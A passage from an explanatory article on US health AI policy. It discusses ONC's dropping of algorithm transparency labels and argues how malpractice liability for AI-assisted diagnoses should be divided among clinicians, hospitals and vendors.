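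ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the labels were really for the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor AI.

ONC is probably right that labels did little at the bedside, just as the accuracy card did little in the traffic-light experiment. But the commenters are more convincing about hospitals, because a team that knows which scanners were rare in a model's training data can test the model first on patients imaged with those scanners. The remaining federal rules don't replace the labels, because many of these tools fall outside FDA review and the nondiscrimination rule covers characteristics such as race, sex and age, not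 scanners.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for it again with every update. A large hospital group may get it, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power and fewer patients on whom to run its own tests of the model.

### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

In malpractice cases, courts generally consider whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. They have rarely applied that test to the use of AI, so a clinician can't be sure how a court would treat her for following a wrong answer from an AI or overriding a right one.

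The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that she examined the patient, made the final decision and could have ordered another test. If she could escape blame by pointing to the AI, she would have less reason to check it. The FDA's exemption also assumes that she relies on her own judgment.

The argument against blaming the clinician is that she often can't know when the AI is likely to be wrong. The vendor chose the training data, and the hospital chose the threshold and had the records that could have revealed a group of patients for whom the AI performs poorly. Blaming her for an error that only the vendor and hospital could have foreseen gives neither of them a reason to prevent the next one.

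Lopsided liability would also lead clinicians to rely on AI too much or too little. Overriding the software leaves a record that the clinician went against its warning, which could look damaging in court. If courts punished only overrides that turned out to be wrong, clinicians would be legally safest following the AI every time, even for the kinds of patient it often gets wrong. Punishing only those who followed wrong advice would instead make it safest to ignore the AI, even where it is more accurate than they are.

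It is fairer to judge a clinician's decision by what she could have known at the time. If the hospital had labelled the AI as unreliable on a certain scanner and she accepted its answer without looking at the scan, her decision is hard to defend. The hospital should bear more of the responsibility if it never tested the AI on that scanner.

This could discourage hospitals from looking for weaknesses, since a record of a known problem is evidence against them. Courts could counter that by also treating a failure to test as negligence, and lawmakers could limit the use of quality-improvement records in lawsuits.

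Under selective deferral, an AI can clear a mammogram that no radiologist reads. If it misses a cancer, there is no clinician to hold responsible, so the hospital and the vendor need to agree beforehand who pays. In the EU, a new product liability directive that explicitly covers software is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. This should help patients claim against the manufacturer of a defective AI.
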